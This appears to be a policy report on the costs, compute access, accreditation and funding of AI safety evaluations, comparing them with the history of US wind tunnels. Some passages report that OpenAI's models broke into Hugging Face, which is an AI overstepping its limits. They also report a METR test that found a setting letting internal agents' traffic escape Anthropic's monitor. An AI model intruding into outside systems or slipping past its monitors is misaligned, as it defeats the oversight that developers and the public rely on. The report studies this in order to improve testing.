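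### The price of a run and the price of an evaluation

Single runs are cheap. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost about $50 and its median cost per success was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For smaller cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives an average cost of around $10 per run and a maximum below $60.

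A university department could afford one run, but one run proves little because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore use many tasks and repeat each one. One of AISI's July analyses included 78 of its cyber tasks. Ten attempts at each would cost about $7,800 at $10 a run. Testing five models would cost $39,000, and the tester would have to pay again for each new checkpoint.

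Better measurements also get steadily more expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 50 million to 400 million tokens takes three doublings, so it would cost up to eight times as much but raise the success rate by only three times that amount.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the research, proposes tracking cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at $100 each produce two successes, the cost per success is $500. A weaker model could therefore cost less per run but far more per success, because the total includes its failed runs. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was the same as its average cost per run.

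None of these figures includes the five months of work on Zero Energy, a range that two models solved the first time AISI used it. AISI still expects to test other companies' models there, but it has to revise the range because a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The next version will test separately whether a model can break in from outside and what it can do once inside.

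AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that ends parts of a test once the estimates are precise or stable enough. This reduces the cost of running tests, but not the cost of employing the people who build the ranges.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation says it started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners.

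Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* lists who can apply: US universities, non-profits, federal agencies and research centres, state, local and tribal agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. A non-profit evaluator would qualify, but OpenAI, Google and small testing companies without a federal grant would not. Applicants also need an institutional email address, which excludes independent researchers.

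Awards last 12 months. Their size depends on which resources a project gets, and some of those have eligibility rules of their own.

The pilot's 2024 call for proposals suited safety researchers well because its themes included making models harder to attack and checking that they obey safety guarantees, according to *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Reviewers judged proposals partly on how well they fitted the themes and how ready the project was to start. Argonne's call covers any of the pilot's focus areas, so evaluation projects compete with work in other sciences. There is no clear figure for the share of NAIRR's capacity that goes to safety or evaluation. Federal agencies can apply through the same call as everyone else, and it is unclear whether NSF also reserves computing time for them.

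Companies supply an important part of the programme. At the launch, Nvidia pledged support worth $30 million and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. OpenAI's credits are useful to evaluators because free processors don't help them test a model that runs only on its developer's servers. But evaluators who use them are testing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits, which puts them in the same position as some of the African projects.

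NSF has since given the programme longer-term funding. In September 2026 it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run an operations centre, according to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. That is $7 million a year, enough to manage access but not to buy a leading supercomputer. NAIRR will probably keep relying on other organisations' machines and credits, and NSF has called its partners' contributions "critical".

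### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), is built around public supercomputers. The largest part of Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, hands out time in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one processor running for one hour. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes:

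| Route | Open to | GPU hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers from academia, industry and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the "AI for Science" priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A full Gateway award is enough to run about five chips continuously for three months. That is ample for a modest evaluation. Sunbird AI's speech recognition test in Uganda, for example, needed about 20 hours of processor time. The largest Open Access award is enough to run 160 chips for a year.

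An evaluator would struggle to get one of the large awards. The priority areas are fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research and engineering biology. A study of whether models help people make pathogens might just fit under engineering biology, but a hacking test would not obviously fit any of them. Applications under the *AI Open Access call* closed on 17 July 2026. A separate science call offered 8 million GPU hours in total, and UKRI said it particularly wanted projects that served the government's five missions, which include economic growth and the health service.

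Most independent evaluators would therefore have to use Gateway. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes it as suitable for newcomers, for trying out code and for benchmarking it before a bigger application. "Benchmarking" here seems to mean checking how well the code runs, not whether a model is dangerous. Rapid Access is for companies developing AI products before launch, so a start-up could use it to test its own product.

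UKRI reserves none of the three routes for safety or evaluation, and there is no clear figure for how much computing time goes to such work. The government promised AISI priority access to AIRR when it set up the institute in 2023, but it is unclear how many hours AISI uses or whether other researchers have to wait because of it.

All three routes provide computing time but no money. A team can use the time to test models that anyone can download, but it still has to pay its staff and, to test a closed model, pay the developer for every token. This steers evaluators towards open models. Those deserve testing too, but the newest abilities are usually in closed models, which evaluators can't test with GPU hours alone. AISI found in July that recent open models hacked about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

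Company donations are less prominent in AIRR than in NAIRR. Intel and Dell are partners in Dawn, another AIRR machine, at Cambridge, but it is unclear whether they donated anything or only sold the equipment. According to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, and access must comply with the law on subsidies to businesses. Kenya's institute, which has no documented computing power of its own, could not use AIRR to repeat the network's tests from Nairobi, and NAIRR's rules would also exclude it.

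### Free if published, full cost if secret

The US Department of Energy charges researchers nothing to use its shared scientific facilities, such as X-ray sources and Argonne's supercomputers, if they intend to publish their results openly. Users who want to keep their results private pay the full cost.

Suppose a public operator applied this rule to a range like Zero Energy. If the range cost $1 million to build and secure (an invented figure) and ten developers each ran one private evaluation on it, each would pay $100,000 towards the range plus about $2,000 for 12 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. A developer willing to publish would pay nothing.

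A company with billions in revenue can easily afford $102,000 to keep its results secret. The rule would therefore do little to make large developers publish, but it would stop the public from subsidising results it never sees. It would matter more to a university group or small non-profit, which could use an expensive range for free if it published its findings.

An AI version would need changes. The free rate depends on an intention to publish, so a developer could use the free time and publish a year after releasing the model. It might also publish only the reassuring results. The operator could address both problems by setting a publication deadline and requiring users to report every test they ran.

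An evaluator who discovers how to make a model help with a biological weapon should tell the developer and the government but not publish the method. Charging that evaluator the full cost of the test would penalise responsible behaviour. The sensible exception for dangerous findings is to keep the test free if the government gets the full results and the public gets a summary.

### NIST's evaluation platform

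NIST's new platform, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), comes closer to publishing everything. NIST (2026) announced on 27 July that its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the platform and that anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules can submit a model, provided it works with the platform's programming interface.

NIST withholds the test data partly because a model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing the answers, so a public test gradually stops measuring ability. Some owners also don't want their data to circulate. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

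In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that names each eligible model and gives its scores, the metric and the uncertainty. The model itself stays confidential. Participation is voluntary, as it is in the European sandboxes.

The platform began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The public safety task involves recognising events in video. None of the tasks measures a model's ability to hack or help with weapons, or the strength of its safeguards. So far, AITE shows whether a model is good at certain jobs, and NIST warns that even those scores may not carry over to new data because they come from so few tasks.

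It was also very small at launch, with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests in four phases, with timing that depends on capacity and demand. NIST tests models in the order they arrive. That is fair to small developers, who don't have to compete with OpenAI for attention, but a model with worrying new abilities could wait behind a harmless one.

An outside group can also submit an original dataset with a task, and NIST will run leading models on it. This gives the group some say in the test's design, even if it has no computing power of its own. A hospital, for example, could have models graded on its own kind of scans. The road map doesn't restrict participation to Americans, so Kenya's institute could propose its mobile-money fraud tasks. NIST still chooses which datasets to accept, and in the early phases it will favour those that are easy to add and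 likely to have an impact. A complicated agent test with simulated tools would probably be hard to add.

### The testbeds in S. 3952

A Senate bill would go further by creating a testing programme that covers dangerous AI abilities. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced S. 3952 on 26 February 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate sent it to the commerce committee. It is unclear whether the committee has acted on it since. The bill lapses if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

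The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would write CAISI into law without giving it new enforcement powers. It would also require NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testbed programme within a year, in coordination with NSF. The programme could use the national laboratories' computers and would work with NAIRR and companies of all sizes. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law.

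Unlike AITE, the programme would have to follow an explicit order of priorities, starting with security vulnerabilities, including those related to autonomous hacking, threats to critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Officials would also have to consider whether its tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequences, which the American preview scheme could miss.

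The bill would also require officials to work out how much computing an evaluation needs, look for ways to reduce it and, where practicable, design tests in high-, medium- and low-computing versions. The low-computing versions would let smaller organisations take part. For hacking, AISI's results suggest using these versions only as a first screen, with a full test for any model that passes, because a strong model can look harmless when the test uses little computing.

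The confidentiality terms favour companies. A company decides which of its contributions are confidential, and these are then exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. NIST and the Energy Department could publish combined figures with the names removed. The bill protects "content" that the company provides and does not mention test results, so it is uncertain whether a company could also use this clause to hide the government's findings about its model.

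The same clause could hinder the tests. It allows only the company and NIST to see the company's confidential material, even though the Energy Department would jointly run the programme and its laboratories might host the classified work. A similar clause covers CAISI, whose evaluations now include staff from other agencies. Read literally, the bill would stop nuclear weapons experts at a national laboratory from seeing confidential details of the model they were meant to test.

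## Independent evaluators: proposals for access, accreditation and pay

Independent evaluators lack the standing of a national institute, and no public computing programme gives them an unreleased model to test. They depend on developers, who usually decide whether to bring in outsiders, whom to choose and how much to show them. Several recent proposals would change some of these terms, with most dealing with access and fewer with pay. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December.

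### What testers get now

Developers' safety policies commit them to little outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI's for outside testing "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use outside assessments, where appropriate, to confirm their own results, add independent methods or bring in missing expertise. Under such loose wording, a developer that expected bad results could choose not to arrange a test.

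Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. They propose four assurance levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a single system. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, which would mean sharing more non-public information and letting auditors examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but that isn't yet feasible.

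Even well-connected testers get only partial information. According to a January 2026 paper on access by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR, an independent testing organisation, in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The results themselves would have been more informative. Testers can get better terms for publication. For METR's May 2026 report on several companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information without requiring their approval before publication. The published version still omits some supporting context and does not mark every omission.

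Testers can also depend on developers for money, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that reduce this dependence. Free credits create a similar dependence, as in the African projects that tested OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits.

### Three levels of access

The January paper sets out what a tester looking for dangerous capabilities could ask for. Each level includes everything in the one before.

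| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, helpful-only versions, classifiers that testers can switch off | The model's standing instructions, topics excluded from training, a list of safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 |
| 2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over how the model selects words, classifiers' responses | Settings for the model's tools, detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 |
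| 3 | Activations, gradients (signals that show how to adjust the model in training), full access to classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 |

The first level gives testers more access than its "black-box" label suggests, because it includes more than use of the public version of a model with its safeguards on.

It would also give more time to the many testers who now get only days. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU Code of Practice. The paper is slightly inconsistent because it describes first-level testers as having too little time to design their own tests, yet gives them the same minimum as second-level testers, who supposedly can.

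Charnock and colleagues think the second level is "clearly within reach" for leading developers today. OpenAI has let outsiders fine-tune models and see log-probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of known weaknesses. These precedents make the level plausible but don't show that a private tester could get all of this access at once. Some of the precedents are several years old, and the classifier details went to government institutes, which a company may trust more. The third level is more speculative. When the paper appeared, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box tests on a closed model, so the evidence for the tests' value came from open models.

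Developers may object that four weeks of testing would delay a release. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and add that the model may change a lot in that time, so the tested version may differ from the one on sale. A company in a hurry could make up for some of the lost time by giving testers deeper access, since testers who see log-probabilities need fewer attempts. But one kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, testers with only black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger) even if they had all the training data.

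### Leaks of model secrets

Deeper access also increases what an evaluator could leak or steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks for the think tank RUSI. It draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The framework covers private testers of closed models, not government testers.

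It ranks the risks by how much access and skill an attacker would need. The lowest level covers operational failures, such as accidentally exposing files or leaving a tester's account open after the work ends. Jailbreaks and stolen login details rank above these. The highest level covers stealing the model, reconstructing it from knowledge of how the company built it, and tampering with it, for instance to insert a backdoor. An attacker can move from one level to another, so an account with modest privileges could lead to something more valuable.

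The example closest to a leak by testers is Meta's LLaMA. In 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against handing over weights, but a weaker one against letting testers study a model through an interface on the developer's own servers. Most of the other examples did not involve evaluators. OpenAI, for instance, suspected DeepSeek of copying its models by sending them huge numbers of queries through an ordinary customer connection. Refusing access to a few testers would do little to prevent this, because any customer could do the same. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of their threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents.

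They oppose blanket restrictions and recommend matching protections to the threat, with responsibility divided between developers and evaluators. Some protections are cheap, such as giving testers only the permissions they need and closing accounts on time, but others could be expensive for a small organisation. A university group might therefore be excluded because it cannot afford the security, even if its tests are good.

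### Working inside the company

Developers can give independent evaluators deeper access without sending secrets elsewhere by having them work in the developer's offices. In such an embedded assessment, evaluators have roughly the access of an employee, including to internal systems, staff and documents. This suits risks that evaluators would be unlikely to find through a remote connection, such as failures in how a company supervises the AI agents it uses for its own research.

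METR piloted the approach in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found that changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, so monitoring could miss it. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

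A second assessment showed that working on site does not guarantee good access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to extend the work from two days to six, but the investigators could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agreement let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

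Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised an embedded team "ongoing access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the two sides agree on four sets of terms before any work begins:

- Access: evaluators get the same access as staff who do similar work. They can ask for more, and the company must give specific reasons for any refusal.
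- Security: evaluators use company devices, under rules on what they may copy, keep or take away.
- Independence: evaluators control their reports, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Legal protection: the company promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and evaluators keep their rights as whistleblowers.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and evaluators would state whether any cuts affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the company failed to resolve would go to its board. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings and disclose only that the review had happened. The clause might attract hesitant companies, but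 they would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst. The paper's final recommendations sensibly leave the clause out.

Embedded evaluators may overhear information unrelated to their work and could later take it to a competitor. A waiting period before they can join a competitor would help. Senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have examined. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could be less of a risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

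The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. The paper recommends continuous assessments because companies' internal systems change so fast, but the Anthropic pilot had one evaluator for three weeks. Few organisations can do this work, and those that can may have to take staff away from pre-deployment tests. Rotating evaluators, so that they don't grow too close to their hosts, would require more people. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply over time. Until then, companies and evaluators will have to choose which risks get continuous attention. The paper's first priorities are monitoring of internal agents, security controls and model alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend).

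### The AEF-1 standard and who counts as independent

Even testers with excellent access can be reluctant to upset the company that granted it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, addressed both access and this reluctance in AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the network.

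AEF-1 requires that evaluators get enough access to assess the characteristics under test. Where relevant, they should also get the model's standing instructions, information about its training, the company's earlier test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to do so too. A flexible access requirement suits a standard that has to cover many kinds of test, but it leaves room to argue over how much access is enough. The three access levels are more specific.

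The Forum spelled out its conditions for embedded work in an open letter in September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter names AEF-1 as one example of how to put such conditions into a standard, and asks for at least the following:

1. No leading AI company owns or governs the evaluator, has other significant business with it or makes payment depend on its findings.
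2. Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, after a time-limited check for sensitive material.
4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
5. They have the access of highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data.

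More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several testing organisations, which could gain work from the idea.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Its rules on family and friends are lax, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then tests that company while she offers him a well-paid job there.

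Some of these gaps look easy to close. For example, an evaluator could disclose a job offer or a relative's shares. But banning anyone with past ties to a developer would be a mistake because qualified people are so scarce.

Bak-Coleman's most difficult objection is that evaluators may soften a report so that the company invites them back. Disclosure can't remove that incentive, since everyone already knows the company controls future access. Removing it would require someone other than the company to choose who tests the next model.

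### A clearinghouse for money and assignments

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit, with direct government oversight of the auditors. Developers that opt in would pay a fee to fund the auditors but could no longer choose their auditor. An auditor that wrote a harsh report could therefore still get its next assignment from the clearinghouse.

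This is the most direct answer to Bak-Coleman's objection, but voluntary participation weakens it. If six developers paid equal fees and one left after a bad report, the pool would lose a sixth of its income. Auditors might then worry about upsetting the industry as a whole, though each auditor would have less to fear from a single client. A compulsory fee would solve this, but it would probably need a law that the industry would resist.

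Another difficulty is who controls the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and wants agencies to oversee private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. But a White House that could influence an agency might also influence a federal clearinghouse. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have already been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A hostile administration could use accreditation to exclude them. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make that harder.

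Accreditation can also protect established firms from competition, because they can handle the paperwork more easily and already have a record to show. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under independent management. Assessors would need a track record in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and strong internal security. Both requirements are reasonable, but a new organisation can't build a track record without access. The clearinghouse proposal tries to solve this by funding new entrants. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates and endorsements for particular specialities, which could let a small group qualify to test, say, biological risks without proving it can audit a whole company.

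Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund separate checks on the quality of audits. Insurers have an interest in this, and car insurers already fund some crash tests.

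### The Accord's auditors

The companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are hiring auditors before any such body exists. The Accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

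The company hires its auditor, so it presumably also chooses and pays the firm. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish an audit or give it to the government, so the only reader of compliance results they imply is the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards. If the auditors then check compliance with those standards, they will judge each company by rules it wrote itself.

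Auditors have also complained about the lack of rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from people in auditing, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so they could gain from stricter entry rules. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company free to choose any auditor can choose an undemanding one.

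The short deadline probably favours large assessment firms that already have staff and standard contracts. Such a firm could confirm that an AI company has a safety team and follows its written procedures, but finding a blind spot like the one METR discovered requires someone who can attack the monitoring system itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

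Making audits compulsory would not settle who chooses the auditor. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance with the law each year, but the developers still hire the auditor themselves. The Accord's companies could improve on this without new legislation by letting someone else assign their auditors, or at least by publishing the audit contracts, including the fee, the auditor's access and the company's right to edit the report.

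## Wind tunnels: industry priority, fees and lost capacity

Whoever funds AI auditors will need a steady source of money for tests that companies might not pay for themselves. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for most of a century. A wind tunnel blows air past an aircraft or a scale model so that engineers can measure the forces on it before the aircraft flies. The federal government built many of the largest tunnels and let private companies test in them alongside military and research users. In 1949 Congress gave industry priority in some of them. By 2004 NASA was trying to recover the full cost of its tunnels from users, and a study warned that this could ruin the ones with few customers.

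### Why aircraft makers shared tunnels

A large wind tunnel is expensive even when no one is using it. In 1994 the National Facilities Study, which involved government and industry, proposed a low-speed tunnel and a transonic one (for speeds around that of sound). It estimated that the two would cost $2.55 billion using commercial practices, or $3.2 billion under normal government procurement. The study concluded that industry alone was not a viable source of funding, according to *Additional Considerations and Future Directions*, part of a National Academies review of the plan.

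Manufacturers also need tunnels irregularly, mostly while they are developing something new. The American society for aerospace engineers describes demand as highly cyclical (AIAA, 2008). A company that owned a tunnel would have to pay for it through the quiet years, whereas companies that share one and have different schedules can each use it when some of the others don't need it.

The public has its own reasons to pay for wind tunnels, because both military aircraft and the airliners that make up a large share of American exports need them. Public ownership can also protect smaller firms. The National Academies expected companies that helped pay for a new tunnel to demand a special say in its prices and use, which would have been a problem for any rival that needed the tunnel.

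### Research, military and company work before 1949

Until 1958 the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, ran the main civilian government tunnels. In principle, NACA did fundamental research, manufacturers did development, and the armed services did testing. NASA's *Model Research*, a history of NACA, calls this division artificial because no clear line separates the three. NACA made the distinction anyway so that it could claim a field of its own without antagonising its clients.

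In practice, NACA also worked on companies' aircraft. Its files for 1929 to 1940 include folders on commercial testing that document changes in its policy on testing and refining manufacturers' prototypes. There is no clear figure for how NACA divided tunnel hours among research, the military and companies, but over the years it became more of a service agency. It responded more to the daily demands of industry and the military and less to its own judgement of where aeronautics was heading.

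NACA at first kept industry representatives off its committees because it feared they would steer research towards their own interests. They gradually won seats, then chairmanships, and finally places on the main committee. According to the history, a committee tends to endorse projects with sponsors among its members and overlook others. The history lists jet propulsion and helicopters among the things that NACA missed or came to late.

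That explanation of how a public tester develops blind spots is plausible, but the history calls its conclusions tentative and doesn't show that industry was to blame. Companies gained influence slowly, and NACA had missed the jet engine by the Second World War, when military officers, officials and scientists still dominated its main committee.

### The access clause of 1949

After the Second World War, American officials discovered how far German engineers had advanced in high-speed flight. In October 1949, the U.S. Congress passed the Unitary Wind Tunnel Plan Act, which authorised up to $136 million for new supersonic tunnels at NACA's laboratories. NACA would operate and staff the tunnels, but they had to be "available primarily to industry for testing experimental models" of aircraft and missiles.

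Under the same clause, NACA had to schedule tests to suit industry's requirements but allocate laboratory time "in accordance with the public interest". That meant giving "proper emphasis" to the needs of each military service and "due consideration" to civilian needs.

Industry's priority therefore helped private business less than it first appears. Much of the industry's work was for the armed services, so a company with a missile contract could claim both industry priority and military emphasis, while one developing an airliner could claim only industry priority. The Act does not specify which should go first if both wanted the same week, though "proper emphasis" sounds stronger than "due consideration". In effect, Congress left NACA to settle such disputes.

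NACA's own research does not appear in the clause. Congress provided for research separately, with up to $10 million for wind tunnels at universities. The same law authorised up to $100 million to set up an Air Force test centre, later named after General Hap Arnold.

When the U.S. Congress replaced NACA with NASA in 1958, it kept the clause and put NASA's administrator in charge. The clause allocates time by type of user, while S. 3952, the Senate bill on AI testbeds, would allocate it by type of risk. A small developer with a worrying model could therefore, in theory, go ahead of a large developer with a harmless one.

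### NASA's rules for company tests

NASA (1986) set out the terms of access in Part 1210 of its federal regulations. The tunnels built under the 1949 plan, at three NASA centres, were primarily for industry's development work, although NASA also had to consider military needs, civilian needs and its own research. In all its other facilities, NASA gave priority to research. A company could still use most of them for a fee, or in a joint programme with NASA, if this was in the public interest.

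NASA then sorted each request into one of four classes:

| Class of work | What it covered | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Company project | Work without a government contract or letter of intent, and any extra tests that a government contractor wanted for itself | All direct and indirect costs |
| Government project | Tests requested by an agency, including tests of a contractor's aircraft | None |
| Consortium of US and foreign companies | Projects of joint or foreign interest, after a foreign policy review | Usually charged |
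| Foreign company project | Work unrelated to American interests or programmes | Generally refused |

Two companies could run similar tests in the same tunnel and get very different bills. A company paid nothing if the Air Force had requested the test, while one developing a business jet with its own money paid the full cost, including a share of the overheads. The test's value to public safety did not affect the fee.

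An applicant wrote to the director of the NASA centre, then met the staff to explain why the test was necessary and why it needed a NASA tunnel. The centre kept a file of all company requests and what happened to them. There is no comparable public list of requests to test with AISI or CAISI, so outsiders can't tell which tests those institutes turned down.

Under the 2008 edition of the rules, NASA charged for the whole time a test occupied the tunnel, from the start of installation until staff had restored the test section to its original condition. Energy and data processing were extra. A company that cancelled on 60 days' notice paid nothing if another project could take its place. With less notice and no replacement, it paid for the scheduled period or for the time the tunnel stood idle, whichever was cheaper. The charge was reasonable, since an empty tunnel still costs money, but a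 small manufacturer with one late prototype would have found it harder to absorb than Boeing.

Customers made most of the decisions about test design. They could choose the number and order of runs, and change the programme as results came in, within limits of safety, energy and time. NASA approved the programme in advance, and its own staff or contractors normally ran the tests. NASA was responsible for the accuracy of the data but not for the conclusions anyone drew from them.

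For a company project, NASA produced a single set of final results, which became the company's property. If NASA later wanted to review them, the company had to lend it a copy. For a government project, the results went to the contractor and the sponsoring agency, and NASA could release them to anyone else only if that agency agreed.

These terms made it safe for competitors to share a tunnel but stopped the operator from building a shared body of knowledge. Two manufacturers could have discovered the same dangerous stall in the same tunnel without either learning of the other's result. Companies also could not get free time by promising to publish, as users of the Energy Department's facilities can.

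NASA (2008) removed Part 1210, effective 14 July 2008, because it said the rule contained errors, overlapped with other policies and did not cover export controls on data. Rules on priority, charges and conduct moved into manuals for the agency, its centres and individual tunnels. NASA can change these manuals more easily than a federal regulation. The removal did not affect the 1949 clause, which was a statute.

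### RAND's warning about full-cost pricing

In the early 2000s NASA and the Defense Department had to decide which wind tunnels to keep. NASA had closed about a third of its test facilities over two decades and had identified more to close. In *Do NASA's Wind Tunnel and Propulsion Test Facilities Serve National Needs?* (2004), Philip Antón and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, assessed the 31 major wind tunnel and engine test facilities that were left. They judged that 29 served national needs and found very little overlap between them.

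RAND rated 84% of the facilities as technically competitive but only 68% as well used. The gap was widest among the supersonic tunnels, where all three were competitive but only one was well used. Half of the eight subsonic facilities, which test at lower speeds, were also underused.

Low use endangered facilities because NASA's full-cost pricing left the remaining users to cover the fixed costs. RAND warned that underused facilities risked "financial collapse". It also blamed decentralised budgets, poor coordination between NASA and its users, and a failure to balance short-term and long-term priorities.

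RAND's brief is good evidence that full-cost pricing threatened underused facilities, but it does not report how many users left because of higher prices or how much testing the facilities lost as a result.

RAND recommended that NASA give shared financial support to the facilities in most danger, so that they did not depend entirely on that year's users. All the facilities RAND wanted to keep cost about $130 million a year to operate, less than 1% of NASA's budget, and the support would have been only part of that. NASA also had a $128 million backlog of maintenance and repairs. RAND wanted NASA to consider long-term needs before closing any poorly used facility.

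NASA seems to have followed some of this advice. Anton, Raman and colleagues (2009), in *An Update of the Nation's Long-Term Strategic Needs*, found that a new NASA test programme had improved support for the facilities. They dropped two of the 29 from their list and observed that use still varied greatly from year to year, so one year of low use is weak evidence about whether the country needs a tunnel.

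### How a full-cost price drives users away

Cost estimates for the low-speed tunnel proposed in 1994 show how lower use raises fees. The National Academies used an operating cost of $5,000 an hour and calculated the additional charge needed to repay construction over 40 years at 6% interest. With the tunnel occupied around the clock, the construction charge would be $9,700 an hour. At half that use it would be $19,300, because the same annual bill would be spread over half as many hours. The total price would therefore rise from $14,700 to $24,300 an hour.

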